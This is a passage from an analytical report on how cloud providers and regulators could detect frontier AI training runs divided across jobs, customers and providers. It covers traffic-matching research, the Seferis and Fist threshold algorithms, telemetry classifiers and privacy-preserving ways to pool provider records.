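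The calculation works only if unrelated jobs drift out of sync. Jobs that follow the same clock, such as backups that start on the hour, stay in sync even when they are unrelated, so checking their timing twenty times provides no more evidence of a link than checking it once.

A sequential handover happens only once, so the analyst can't repeat the check. Suppose the 10,000 jobs last 20 days on average, so that about 500 start each day, or 21 an hour. In the hour after a checkpoint leaves one provider, about 21 unrelated jobs will start. The true successor may start later, because it may have to wait for machines.

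More detail about the handover can narrow the list. Few of the 21 jobs will begin by loading 5.7 terabytes, and a matching byte count would be even stronger evidence. However, a checkpoint's size depends mainly on the number of parameters, so different customers can have checkpoints of the same size. Anyone who downloads Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and continues training it will have a model with 405 billion parameters, the same number as in the running example.

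### Research on matching encrypted traffic

Security researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than 20 years. Intruders often route their connections through a chain of hacked computers, and defenders want to match the encrypted traffic entering a computer with the traffic leaving it. The same methods apply to Tor, a network that sends traffic through three relays so that no single relay can reveal both who a user is and which site they visit.

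Early methods compared periods of activity and silence, or used standard statistics such as correlation. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) reports that the best earlier system for Tor needed about 100 MB of traffic over five minutes from each connection, and that its developers had tested it on only 50 connections. Nasr and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise how Tor distorts the timing and size of data packets. With about 900 packets per connection, it matched 96% correctly, compared with 4% for the older system.

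Later systems also divide each connection into short time windows and combine the results. One of them, DeepCoFFEA, uses 11 overlapping windows. A pair of connections gets a vote in each window where it ranks among the most similar, and it counts as a match only if it gets enough votes. A chance resemblance in one window is therefore unlikely to cause a false match, although *Early-MFC* (2025) points out that voting works only when most of the windows give the right answer.

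These methods perform worse when true pairs are rare. In *InstantCoFFEA*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a faster version of the voting method and tested it in two settings. In the first, every connection had a partner. In the second, they used a simulation of Tor to estimate what someone who runs about 1% of its capacity would see. That came to 13,889 connections on one side and 36,300 on the other, and only 352 of the roughly 504 million possible pairs were true. They scored each method by the share of its reported matches that were correct, averaged over strict and loose settings, with 1 as a perfect score. Between the first setting and the second, their method's score fell from 0.96 to 0.53 and DeepCoFFEA's fell from 0.94 to 0.42. They conclude that computing power is no longer a serious limit and that the main obstacle is now the rarity of true pairs.

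In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) give a similar warning about hacked computers. If a million pairs of connections cross a network each hour and ten of those pairs are real, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms. On remote-login traffic observed at the edge of a network, their own system found 99.2% of real pairs at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and 71.0% at one in 100,000. An improved version found 94.6% at the lower rate.

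The system's main weakness was its sensitivity to timing disturbances. One type of traffic followed a fixed polling schedule rather than moving whenever there was data to send, and the system found only 0.4% of those pairs at the stricter error rate. On a mixture of traffic types, it found 17.4% of pairs, and the improved version found 41.3%.

An error rate of one in 100,000 would still give 500 false links among 50 million pairs of training jobs, as many as there are true pairs in the example above. But training jobs should be easier to match than website visits in some ways. They run for months rather than seconds, and true pairs are about 14 times more common in the example than in the Tor simulation.

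In another way, training jobs are harder to link than Tor connections. A Tor relay passes on the data it receives, so the traffic on its two sides has nearly the same pattern. Two training sites send different updates to a synchroniser, and only the size and approximate time of those updates need to agree. Researchers can also generate any number of Tor connections with known matches, but nobody has a comparable collection of divided training runs. Seferis and Fist note that public datasets of ordinary cloud jobs do not represent frontier training either.

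### The closest tests on training traffic

Alibaba Cloud's SkeletonHunter comes closest to linking machines by the timing of their training traffic. Alibaba built it to find network faults. To choose which connections to test, Alibaba has to identify which network cards work together, but it can't look inside customers' models for privacy reasons. Instead, SkeletonHunter measures each card's traffic once a second, converts the measurements into frequencies, and groups cards with similar bursts. A consistent time shift between groups reveals their order, because traffic bursts occur earlier on machines that hold a model's first layers than on those that hold later layers.

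Liu and colleagues report that SkeletonHunter ran on the live service for more than ten months and found network faults with 98.2% precision. That precision would be hard to achieve if the traffic patterns were often misleading, but it does not measure how well the system groups cards. SkeletonHunter also had a much easier task than an analyst looking for a divided run, because it already had data on which containers belonged to each job and how many GPUs the job used. In addition, two customers who train similar models on the same hardware may well have similar traffic rhythms.

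Timing also helped Anthropic link the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, but the company had prompts and payment details to compare as well, so the case is limited evidence of how reliable timing would be for rented GPUs.

### Unrelated customers who act together

Even a perfect test against chance would not prove that two jobs belong to one training run. Yuan and Shou point out that if two series depend on each other, either one influences the other or both have a common cause. Cloud customers have many common causes:

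- A provider's maintenance or a power failure stops every job in a region at once.
- Companies schedule backups for midnight or the top of the hour.
- When the price of spare GPUs falls, many customers start jobs within minutes.
- A slow storage service delays all the jobs that read from it.

If a power failure stops 200 jobs, it creates 19,900 pairs with a shared pause. The provider can correct for this by checking how many other customers' jobs paused at the same time. A pause that only two jobs share, in different regions and on different hardware, is far stronger evidence of a link than one that affects a whole data center. Comparing the suspected pair with other jobs in the same regions would also reveal daily patterns that all customers follow.

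Irregular exchange can hide a true link. Kryś and colleagues warn that developers could disguise the pattern of exchanges, for instance by varying the interval. Varying the interval would defeat a search for a fixed 38-minute rhythm, but it would not by itself defeat a comparison of both ends. Sites that exchange updates at the same irregular times still match each other, and the table of bursts above suggests that they match more distinctively.

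The comparison is less reliable if the sites exchange updates at different times without waiting for one another, as in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo. Such a run might have no shared bursts and few shared pauses. The analyst would have to rely on the steady volume of traffic between each site and the synchroniser, and on finding out who rents the synchroniser.

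## Does the best-known detection method work?

The best-known method for detecting a divided training run, from Seferis and Fist, would flag all five parts of the running example without having to link them, but only because each part is large. Smaller parts do need linking, and for those the method relies on the provider already knowing that they belong to one customer. The method uses records covered in the previous sections, such as customer identities, chip-hours and data transfers. Its first algorithm sorts jobs by whether they might be training, and its second adds up each customer's jobs.

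Seferis and Fist presented the argument at a machine-learning conference in 2025 and published the full paper in March 2026. Besides sequential and parallel division, they consider masking, or making training look like other work, such as a weather simulation or a chatbot answering users. They argue case by case that the algorithms would catch nearly all of these evasion tactics, but they did not test the algorithms on real or simulated jobs. The case for the method therefore depends on its assumptions and thresholds.

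### The five assumptions

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of every job without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names.
5. Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

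The assumption about measurements is the safest, because providers need most of these records for billing and maintenance. If regulators also wanted proof of what code a customer ran, it would have to come from the chips, and building in that capability could take two to four years.

The limit of ten providers is harder to defend. It is based on the number of companies that could host a whole frontier run, but more companies could host part of a divided one. Seferis and Fist say the exact number is not significant, which is true for a calculation inside one provider, but a regulator would have to collect reports from every additional provider. They acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part, and see the main obstacle as political.

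Seferis and Fist also use the 18-month assumption to define success. They regard the situation as "effectively safe" if a developer can avoid detection only by taking three years or more, because the frontier will have advanced by then. They do not try to make a secret training run impossible.

### Sorting jobs into three classes

The first algorithm classifies a job as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with thresholds: the total number of operations (C), the number of operations per second (R) and the bandwidth between servers (B).

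| Thresholds that the job reaches | Class |
|---|---|
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Non-training |

The provider calculates operations from the peak speed of the rented chips, so a customer cannot lower the figure by running the chips slowly. But the figure is too high for nearly every job. At 40% utilisation, it is 2.5 times the number of operations the chips perform.

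For this step, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, because the parts of a divided run are smaller than the whole. At peak speed, one H100 would take about 281,000 hours to perform 10^24 operations, which would cost about $560,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Any job of that size counts as potential training, whatever it does. The bandwidth threshold probably catches many smaller jobs too, because Seferis and Fist set it at the speed of the best connections between GPUs, which providers use in their AI clusters.

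Seferis and Fist made the classes this broad on purpose, because they would rather inspect a job that turns out to be harmless than miss a dangerous one. They do not claim to be able to reliably classify jobs as training, inference (the use of a finished model) or non-AI work, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem.

The paper argues that developers can mask a training job only by adding fake traffic or extra computation. They cannot remove the computation that training needs, so the job stays above the thresholds. This is convincing for the number of operations, particularly because the provider counts rented chips. It is less convincing for bandwidth, because low-communication training sharply reduces the data that machines need to exchange. But a large job with little traffic is still included, because a job has to reach only one threshold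 to count as potentially training. The argument gives good reason to think that the algorithm would miss few large training jobs, but it does not show how many other jobs the algorithm would include.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm takes a customer ID and a list of that customer's active jobs. It labels the customer either "benign" or "to-be-inspected". For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the last, it does the following:

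1. It collects the jobs that might be training.
2. It takes every set of jobs that run one after another and adds up their operations. If the total reaches C, or the total divided by the combined duration reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.
3. It takes every set of jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data (D), and applies the same two tests.
4. It applies the tests again to mixed sets of sequential and parallel jobs that exchange more than D.

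In this algorithm, C is the threshold in the law, such as 10^26, and not the lower value from the first step.

The published version needs two corrections before a provider could use it. Its list of active jobs includes only running or scheduled jobs, so a finished job may drop out before its successor appears. A provider would have to keep finished jobs on the list for at least the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a training run. The algorithm also collects only jobs in the "potentially training" class, which leaves out those it has already identified as training. The accompanying explanation suggests that Seferis and Fist meant to include both classes, so the calculations below include both.

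### Setting the four thresholds

| Threshold | What it measures | How Seferis and Fist set it | Value for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Total operations | The threshold in the law | 10^26 |
| R | Operations per second | Low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years | 1.06 × 10^18 |
| B | Bandwidth between servers | The speed of the best GPU connections | About 50 GB per second for each H100 |
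| D | Data exchanged between jobs | Model size times number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude | 527 TB, if reduced 1,000-fold |

Seferis and Fist describe how to choose the thresholds, but give a number only for C. The other values in the table apply their descriptions to the running example. For R, three years is about 94.6 million seconds, so

10^26 operations / (94.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

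An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, so about 1,070 of them reach R. If the chosen period is four years, about 800 are enough.

| Job | H100 chips | Rate at peak speed, as a multiple of R | Operations at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 29,000 | 27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| One of five parallel parts | 5,800 | 5.4 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| One of five sequential parts | 29,000 | 27 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

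Every part exceeds R by a wide margin, though none reaches C. A provider that saw only one part would mark its customer for inspection without knowing about the other four. Seferis and Fist are therefore right that splitting a fast run into a sequence of parts does not hide it.

The rate threshold, R, makes the cumulative threshold, C, almost redundant. Any customer that reaches 10^26 operations in less than three years must have averaged more than R, so the rate test would already have flagged it. When C does matter, the provider should not calculate the customer's total from peak speeds, because a run of 4 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation would appear to have reached 10^26.

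### Who else exceeds the rate threshold

Any other customer with more than about 1,070 H100s also exceeds R, including companies that don't train AI models. Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so fewer than 500 are enough to exceed R. The 2,000 or more B200s that ByteDance rented from Nscale in Norway would reach about four times R, even if ByteDance used them only to recommend videos.

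*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) distinguishes compute from computational power. Compute is the amount of work a customer has done over a period, and thresholds for training runs refer to this amount. Computational power is the capacity a customer has at one moment, which matters for limits on how much a provider may supply. R measures computational power, so a regulator who relied on it would be choosing customers by the number of chips they rent, although the law refers to the operations in one training run.

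Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they think only a few providers and developers can afford frontier training, so the cost of a false alarm is "not too high". (They call this error a false negative, but they mean a false positive.) However, many companies that cannot afford frontier training also exceed R. Seferis and Fist put the cost of training a frontier model at around $100 million, whereas 1,070 H100s for 100 days would cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. They do not estimate how many customers exceed R or what an inspection would involve, so it is hard to judge whether a regulator could inspect them all.

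### Could better classification reduce the number of inspections?

A provider could inspect fewer customers if it could tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether the readings that Nvidia GPUs already produce are good enough for this. The study recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of these reveals a customer's code or data.

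Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other activity such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised in some way. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on 30-second stretches of runs that were not in its training data. It was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly labelled 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

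Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs above R, of which 50 are training, and these error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag about 49 of the training jobs and 29 others, so the provider would have 78 jobs to inspect instead of 1,000. The provider could also watch each job for weeks, though the classifier would probably still get some unusual jobs wrong every time.

The same study suggests that fixed thresholds alone cannot distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 non-training setups on an H100 by operations per byte of memory traffic, and 35% looked like training on that measure. The classifier did better because it used changes over time, such as regular rises and falls in power. Training also takes about three times as many operations per token as inference.

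Disguises usually reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly. Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. It detected an average of 95.2% of the training disguised with families it had not been trained on. That average excludes disguises that exploited knowledge of the classifier's internal workings, for which the rate was between 43% and 87%. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because a large run needs thousands.

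However, none of the experiments used more than one eight-GPU machine, and a 5,800-chip part would fill 725 of them. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because their machines have to communicate so much, but they did not test this. They also did not test chips from other makers, such as the Trainium chips and TPUs that Anthropic trains on. Finally, they assume that nobody can falsify the readings, which may be hard to guarantee if a customer rents whole machines and controls the operating system.

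Seferis and Fist's defence depends less on accurate classification than Rahman and Tajdari suggest when they say it "collapses" if customers can disguise training from the provider. The first algorithm includes large jobs because of their size, so a disguised job of 5,800 chips still counts as potential training. Poor classification mainly leads to more unnecessary inspections. Disguised training becomes a danger if the provider starts using a classifier to clear customers, because a successful disguise would then remove a training job from the total.

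The provider's electricity meters could supply evidence that customers cannot alter. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the rhythm in a facility's power use when chips train in step. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took at least two readings a second. Only one of the eight disguises they tested worked. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day they still detected at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

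Those results come from simulated data centers, and one meter may cover several customers' jobs. Both studies address whether a job is training but not which model it trains, so even a perfect classifier would only reduce the number of jobs a provider has to try to link.

### Lowering the thresholds over time

Training methods improve, so training a model with given abilities takes fewer operations each year. Seferis and Fist use an estimate of threefold improvement per year. They propose that experts review the thresholds regularly, and argue that the algorithms would stay valid because only the numbers would change.

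The numbers could soon become impractical, though. After three years at that pace, a developer would need only 1/27 as many operations for the same abilities. If a regulator lowered R to match, about 40 H100s (five servers) would reach it. The regulator would then have to inspect a very large number of customers, most of them universities and ordinary companies. It could instead leave R unchanged and concentrate on the newest models, which tend to use more computing each year, but developers could then train models with older levels of ability without inspection.

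Seferis and Fist also discuss developers who start from a model someone else has published. Removing such a model's safety training can take little computing, so their algorithms would probably not detect it. They see this as mostly a future risk because they consider current models safe. If dangerous abilities appeared only in models trained with about 100 times as much computing as current ones, starting from a current model would save a developer very little of that computing.

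### When does adding jobs together matter?

Adding sequential jobs together rarely changes the result, because the combined rate is an average of the individual rates and can't exceed the fastest job's. Suppose a customer uses 900 H100s for 60 days and then 1,000 for 40 days. Both jobs are below R, and so is their combined rate, which is equivalent to 940 H100s. The total could eventually reach 10^26, but a customer whose jobs all stay below R would need more than three years to reach it. The rate threshold therefore achieves the delay Seferis and Fist wanted without linking jobs.

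Adding sequential jobs together can still produce a misleading report, because the algorithm does not require evidence that a checkpoint passed from one job to the next, or even that the jobs trained similar models. A customer that steadily rents 1,000 H100s for unrelated projects would reach 10^26 operations in about 3.2 years if the chips ran at peak speed. The label "to-be-inspected" is fair for this customer, but a provider would be wrong to report that the customer had crossed the threshold. The provider would first need evidence that a checkpoint passed between jobs, such as a data transfer the size of a checkpoint.

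The rates of parallel jobs add up. Three jobs of 500 H100s each are individually below R, but together they use 1,500 and exceed it. To finish the running example in 100 days with every part below R, a developer would have to divide it into at least 28 parallel parts, or fewer if it accepted a longer run. The provider would then have to link the parts, which the algorithm does based on how much data they exchange.

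### How much exchanged data is suspicious?

In ordinary training, each site in the running example would send 527 petabytes of updates. Seferis and Fist would set D a "few orders of magnitude" lower for safety. The traffic figures in the section on data movement show that the choice of D makes a large difference.

| Reduction | D | Updates every 38 minutes, 16-bit (3.1 PB) | The same, compressed 146-fold (42 TB) | One full checkpoint (5.7 TB) |
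|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 5.3 PB | Below D | Below D | Below D |
| 1,000-fold | 527 TB | Above D | Below D | Below D |
| 10,000-fold | 53 TB | Above D | Below D | Below D |
| 100,000-fold | 5.3 TB | Above D | Above D | Above D |

A threshold of 20 terabytes would distinguish the compressed updates from a single checkpoint, but an account that supplied another account with its 33 terabytes of training data would also exceed the threshold. A provider would do better to combine a low value of D with a test for repeated exchanges.

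Seferis and Fist argue that parallel runs would remain detectable even if developers reduced their traffic 1,000-fold or more. In the running example, a 1,000-fold reduction would still leave a conspicuous 527 terabytes, but the compressed updates reduce traffic about 12,500-fold. Seferis and Fist relied on experiments from 2023 and 2024 with models of up to a billion parameters, in which developers used four servers of eight chips each and reduced traffic 500-fold. They doubted that such methods would work at the frontier. Researchers have still not tested the methods at that scale, but the 72-billion-parameter run that Rahman describes weakens that doubt.

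Seferis and Fist do identify one case in which their method would fail: training that requires almost no exchange of data. A mixture-of-experts model contains many specialised sub-networks, called experts. One research team has trained experts separately, then combined them with a short period of joint training. The separate jobs might exchange nothing until they finish. Seferis and Fist point out that nobody had shown this to work for a frontier model. If it did, they say, regulators might need chips that certify what they are running.

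The method could miss training jobs that exchange data only through a central synchroniser, as in Google's design, a problem the paper does not discuss. The synchroniser would probably fall below every threshold in the first algorithm and so be classified as non-training. The second algorithm would then exclude it and find no data exchange between the jobs. A provider could correct this by including any account that regularly transfers data to several large GPU jobs, whatever the account's size.

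### The customer ID

The second algorithm starts from a customer ID, so someone must first decide which accounts belong to that customer. Seferis and Fist argue that names, billing addresses, payment cards and login addresses let providers "essentially know which customer runs which workloads". That is a reasonable claim about the company that signed the contract, but not about its owners or a reseller's clients.

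If the five companies from the section on ownership (Lab, Lab Asia, Sister, Venture and Reseller) each have their own ID, the provider runs the algorithm five times. With 5,800 H100s each, all five exceed R. But if each rented only 900, the algorithm would label all of them "benign", however much data they exchanged, because it looks for exchanges only between jobs with the same ID. Using the ultimate parent as the ID would combine Lab, Lab Asia and Sister, whose 2,700 chips exceed R. Venture and Reseller would still count as separate customers and be labelled "benign".

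For parallel jobs, a fairly simple remedy is for the provider to look for exchanges among all of its large jobs, regardless of who holds the accounts. If Lab's machines and Venture's machines sent each other an update every 38 minutes, the traffic would be evidence of a link, and the provider could ask both companies to explain it. The provider would have to compare many more pairs of jobs, but chance matches should be uncommon because its flow records identify both accounts in a direct transfer.

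The remedy works only when both jobs are at the same provider. If Lab rents from one company and Venture from another, neither provider has both jobs on its list. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, audits that add up each customer's computing from billing records and allocation logs have the same weakness and would probably need a platform for sharing information between providers.

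## Why can no single provider see a run divided among competitors?

A provider has records only of its own customers and machines. If a run extends to competitors, those records show a job exchanging data with outside addresses, but not who is using those addresses or how much computing those users have done. Providers could combine their records in several ways, some of which keep most of the data secret, but they would still need evidence of which records belong to the same run.

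### What each of the five providers knows

Suppose the five companies from the section on ownership each rent from a different provider. Lab directs the work, and Reseller sublets chips to Lab and to other clients. The parts train in parallel and exchange updates directly.

| Provider | Customer in its records | Operations | Outside addresses that the jobs contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lab | 2 × 10^25 | Addresses at B, C, D and E |
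| B | Lab Asia | 2 × 10^25 | Addresses at A, C, D and E |
| C | Sister | 2 × 10^25 | Addresses at A, B, D and E |
| D | Venture | 2 × 10^25 | Addresses at A, B, C and E |
| E | Reseller | 6 × 10^25, for clients it has not named | Addresses at A, B, C and D, and many others |

Provider A can see that Lab's machines exchange data with an address at Provider B every 38 minutes, but it can't see that B rents the address to Lab Asia. No provider has recorded 10^26 operations. Provider E has recorded the most, but it can't tell how many of them were for Lab. If the parts ran in sequence, each provider would instead see 29,000 chips busy for 20 days and one or two checkpoint-sized transfers.

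Suppose each provider has 40 customers of about this size. The 200 customers form 19,900 pairs. Each provider can compare the 780 pairs among its own customers, or 3,900 pairs across all providers. The other 16,000 pairs involve two providers, so nobody can check them. These include all ten pairs from Lab's run.

A single provider with the same 200 customers in five regions could check every pair just by combining its regional records. It knows which account used each address, measures all the jobs in the same way, and can ask both customers to explain their traffic.

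### What the joined records add

| Fact | Records that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Lab's and Lab Asia's machines exchange updates | Flow records, plus both providers' lists of which customer used which address |
| The five jobs pause at the same times | Activity logs from all five providers |
| Lab, Lab Asia and Sister have one ultimate parent | Three customer records, plus ownership data |
| The run has reached 10^26 operations | All five operation counts, plus evidence that the jobs share a run |

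A regulator wants to know whether five customer records, one from each provider, belong to the same training run, and adding up their compute can't establish that alone. With 40 customers at each of the five providers, there are 40^5, or about 102 million, ways to choose one customer from each. If all the customers use about the same amount of compute, every one of those combinations totals roughly 10^26 operations, so the analyst needs some other reason to group a particular five.

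A common identifier, such as the ultimate parent company, is one such reason. If every provider has recorded the parent correctly, it connects Lab, Lab Asia and Sister, but not Venture or Reseller.

The other is a traffic match, which can connect all five jobs whatever names the customers use and shows which of Reseller's machines took part. The analyst can then count 2 × 10^25 operations from Reseller's account and leave out the 4 × 10^25 that belong to other clients. But a sequential run may have only one transfer to match, so the identifier matters more there.

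### Four ways to join the records

| Design | What the participants send | Who sees it | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries between providers | A company number, or the address, time and size of a transfer | The competitors that receive the query | Links that a provider already suspects | Runs that nobody suspects |
| Industry register | Each large customer's identifier, ultimate parent, operations and dates | The register's operator | Parts with the same identifier | Parts under false or unrelated names |
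| Reports to a government body | The same | One agency | The same, plus links that officials find in other government records | False names that officials can't trace, and reports sent to another government |
| The developer's own report | The run's total operations and the sites that took part | One agency | Honestly reported runs, including those that use resellers or private clusters | Developers that lie or stay silent |

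Egan and Heim thought each provider would have to check its own records for companies posing as several customers, and that providers would then share information to find companies that bought from several of them. The scheme could use the identity details that Egan and Heim wanted providers to collect, such as proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the owners' names and home addresses. Adding up compute requires far fewer of these details. A register could work with a company number, an ultimate parent, a count of operations and the dates, so providers would not need to share home addresses with competitors.

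Direct queries involve the least data. A provider that has noticed an odd pattern could send a competitor the address, time and size of a transfer, without naming the customer and so revealing whom it serves. The competitor might at first answer only whether the address belonged to an account with more than 1,000 GPUs. Such a query could connect Lab's machines with Venture's even though the two companies have different owners on paper. But a provider has to suspect something before it asks, and a job with 5,800 chips may look normal.

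A register works without prior suspicion because it includes every large customer from the start. The operator adds up the entries with the same identifier and alerts the providers only when a total exceeds the threshold. But the register would also show which AI companies buy how much computing power from whom, which competitors and thieves would value.

Reporting to government keeps that list away from competitors. To protect privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That works for a run at one provider. In the example, however, every customer is below the threshold and gives its provider no such grounds, so the agency would receive no reports to add up. This privacy protection therefore conflicts with the aim of finding divided runs, unless providers have some other way to compare records first.

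Governments can face the same problem across national borders. Heim and colleagues propose that American providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, on condition that the two governments exchange some information. If Lab Asia is in a different country from Lab, reports on the two would go to different agencies, and each agency would have an incomplete total. Heim and colleagues also favour an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Common standards would make the reports comparable, but the agencies would still have to combine them.

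Normally, only the developer knows the size of the whole run. Its report can include a reseller's machines and its own data centers without anyone having to link the separate jobs, but the report is difficult to check. Heim and colleagues point out that the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report large runs but specified no way to verify the reports.

Provider records could supply that check. If Lab declared 8 × 10^25 operations at four named providers, an agency could ask those four for their records, which is much easier than searching for unknown links among 200 customers. It could also ask other providers whether they had a customer from the same group. Developer reports and provider reports therefore work better together, since the agency can use a declaration to decide where to look and then check in the provider records whether the declaration is complete.

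### Providers and clusters outside the scheme

The three designs that rely on providers all miss computing that no participating provider sold. If E stayed out, the other four could establish a total of at most 8 × 10^25 operations, although their flow records would show that the jobs also exchanged data with addresses at E. Unexplained traffic like this is a reason to question the customer, but it doesn't reveal how much computing took place at E.

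Developers' own clusters are a bigger gap, because many leading AI companies have them. Heim and colleagues argue that internal use should count the same way as customers' use, so that a company can't escape the rules by owning its machines. But a company that reports on itself has an incentive to report too little, and a provider with close financial ties to a developer may have one too. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would at least show who owned enough chips for a large training run.

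The 2023 order also had a rule for clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, but it would not have helped in the running example. That threshold is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and even undivided, the run would have used only 29,000 chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the rule would not capture every cluster capable of frontier training.

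### Regional totals and lists of large customers

Heim and Egan proposed a lighter form of reporting in a December 2023 comment to the US Commerce Department. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), but the comment gave the two researchers' own views. American providers would tell the department every six months how much AI computing they had contracted to each region of the world. Information would go only from industry to government, which Heim and Egan hoped would reduce problems with competition law.

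They meant these totals as an early warning about countries. A sharp rise in smaller purchases by Chinese companies, for example, might mean that developers there were dividing their runs to avoid reports, or that they were sending smaller jobs abroad to free up chips at home.

Such totals are too coarse to reveal one run. Suppose all the buyers except Lab Asia are in one country, whose companies already rent 300,000 H100s. The four orders would add 23,200 chips, or about 8%, and ordinary growth could easily account for that. The reports are also too infrequent, since a 100-day run that began just after one report would end almost three months before the next.

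For individual companies, Heim and Egan recommended comparing lists of customers that were approaching the compute threshold. A provider would learn only whether such a customer also used significant amounts of computing elsewhere. The lists have to start low enough, though. If an equal division among n providers is to appear on them, the starting point can be no higher than

compute threshold / n

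To catch a run of 10^26 operations split equally among five providers, each provider would have to list customers starting at 2 × 10^25 operations. With ten providers, the starting point falls to 10^25, which about 2,900 H100s would perform in 100 days. A lower starting point puts more customers on the lists, including many with no connection to frontier AI, so it becomes more important to compare the lists without revealing them.

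### Why hashing a company number is weak protection

A simple idea is for providers to exchange hashes of their customers' company numbers instead of the numbers themselves. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can practically run the calculation backwards. Two providers could therefore find shared customers by looking for strings that appear on both lists.

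But a competitor can find the original numbers by guessing, without reversing the hash. A nine-digit tax number has at most a billion possible values. A computer that calculates ten million hashes per second can try all of them in 100 seconds and see which ones are on the other provider's list. The legal entity identifiers described earlier are longer, but the full list of them is public, so there are even fewer values to try.

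The providers could mix a secret key into every hash to stop outsiders from testing their guesses, but every provider in the scheme would know the key and could still test its own. *Project Aurora* (2023), a Bank for International Settlements study of how banks could jointly detect money laundering, describes a similar problem with encrypted customer data. Replacing a name with a code does not make the data anonymous if somebody can use a key or outside information to trace the code back to the customer.

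### How private set intersection finds common customers

Private set intersection prevents this guessing because each provider uses a secret that it never shares. Heim and Egan recommended the technique but did not set out a procedure. One standard version relies on the fact that the order of two powers makes no difference: (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a. It works like this:

1. Providers A and B agree on a large prime number and on a way to convert each customer's identifier into a number, x.
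2. A chooses a secret power, a, and B chooses a secret power, b.
3. A raises each of its customers' numbers to the power a, divides by the prime and keeps only the remainder. It sends the remainders to B.
4. B raises each remainder to the power b, again keeps only what is left after division by the prime, and returns the results in the same order.
5. B does the same to its own customers' numbers with the power b and sends the results to A in random order. A raises them to the power a.
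6. A now has two lists that both secrets have disguised. Any number on both lists belongs to a common customer.

A small example shows why this works. Let the prime be 23, a be 3 and b be 7. The providers use the ultimate parent's identifier, so Lab and Lab Asia both have the number 5.

| Customer | Starting number | After its own provider's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, at A | 5 | 10 | 14 |
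| Another customer of A | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Lab Asia, at B | 5 | 17 | 14 |
| Another customer of B | 8 | 12 | 3 |

For Lab, 5^3 is 125, which leaves 10 after division by 23, and 10^7 leaves 14. For Lab Asia, 5^7 leaves 17, and 17^3 also leaves 14. Because the results match, A knows that Lab's group is also a customer of B. A sees the numbers 17 and 12 from B, but with a realistically large prime it could not work out which companies they represent. It also can't test a guess by itself, as it could with hashes, because it doesn't know B's secret.

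Provider A learns how many customers are on provider B's list. A could also cheat by adding companies that are not its customers to its own list, to find out whether they buy from B. An auditor could check each provider's list against its bills, or the scheme could send the matches only to a regulator.

The procedure finds only exact matches. If A enters Lab's own number and B enters Lab Asia's, the providers will miss the link. They will miss Venture and Reseller even if every provider enters the ultimate parent's number. Private set intersection protects the customer lists, but it can't correct a wrong or incomplete identifier.

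### How providers can reveal only totals above a line

Two providers can know that they share a customer without knowing how much computing it has used in total. They can calculate the total with secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result from inputs that each party keeps secret.

In the simplest version, three organisations that don't fully trust one another, such as an industry body, a regulator and a university, each run a server. Each provider splits its figure into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and sends one to each server. Suppose all five providers have recorded the same identifier for their part of the run. The table gives operations in units of 10^25 and keeps only the last two digits of every sum.

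| Provider | True figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 37 | 81 | 84 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 60 | 27 |
| C | 2 | 90 | 44 | 68 |
| D | 2 | 53 | 9 | 40 |
| E | 2 | 71 | 26 | 5 |
| Sum, last two digits | 10 | 66 | 20 | 24 |

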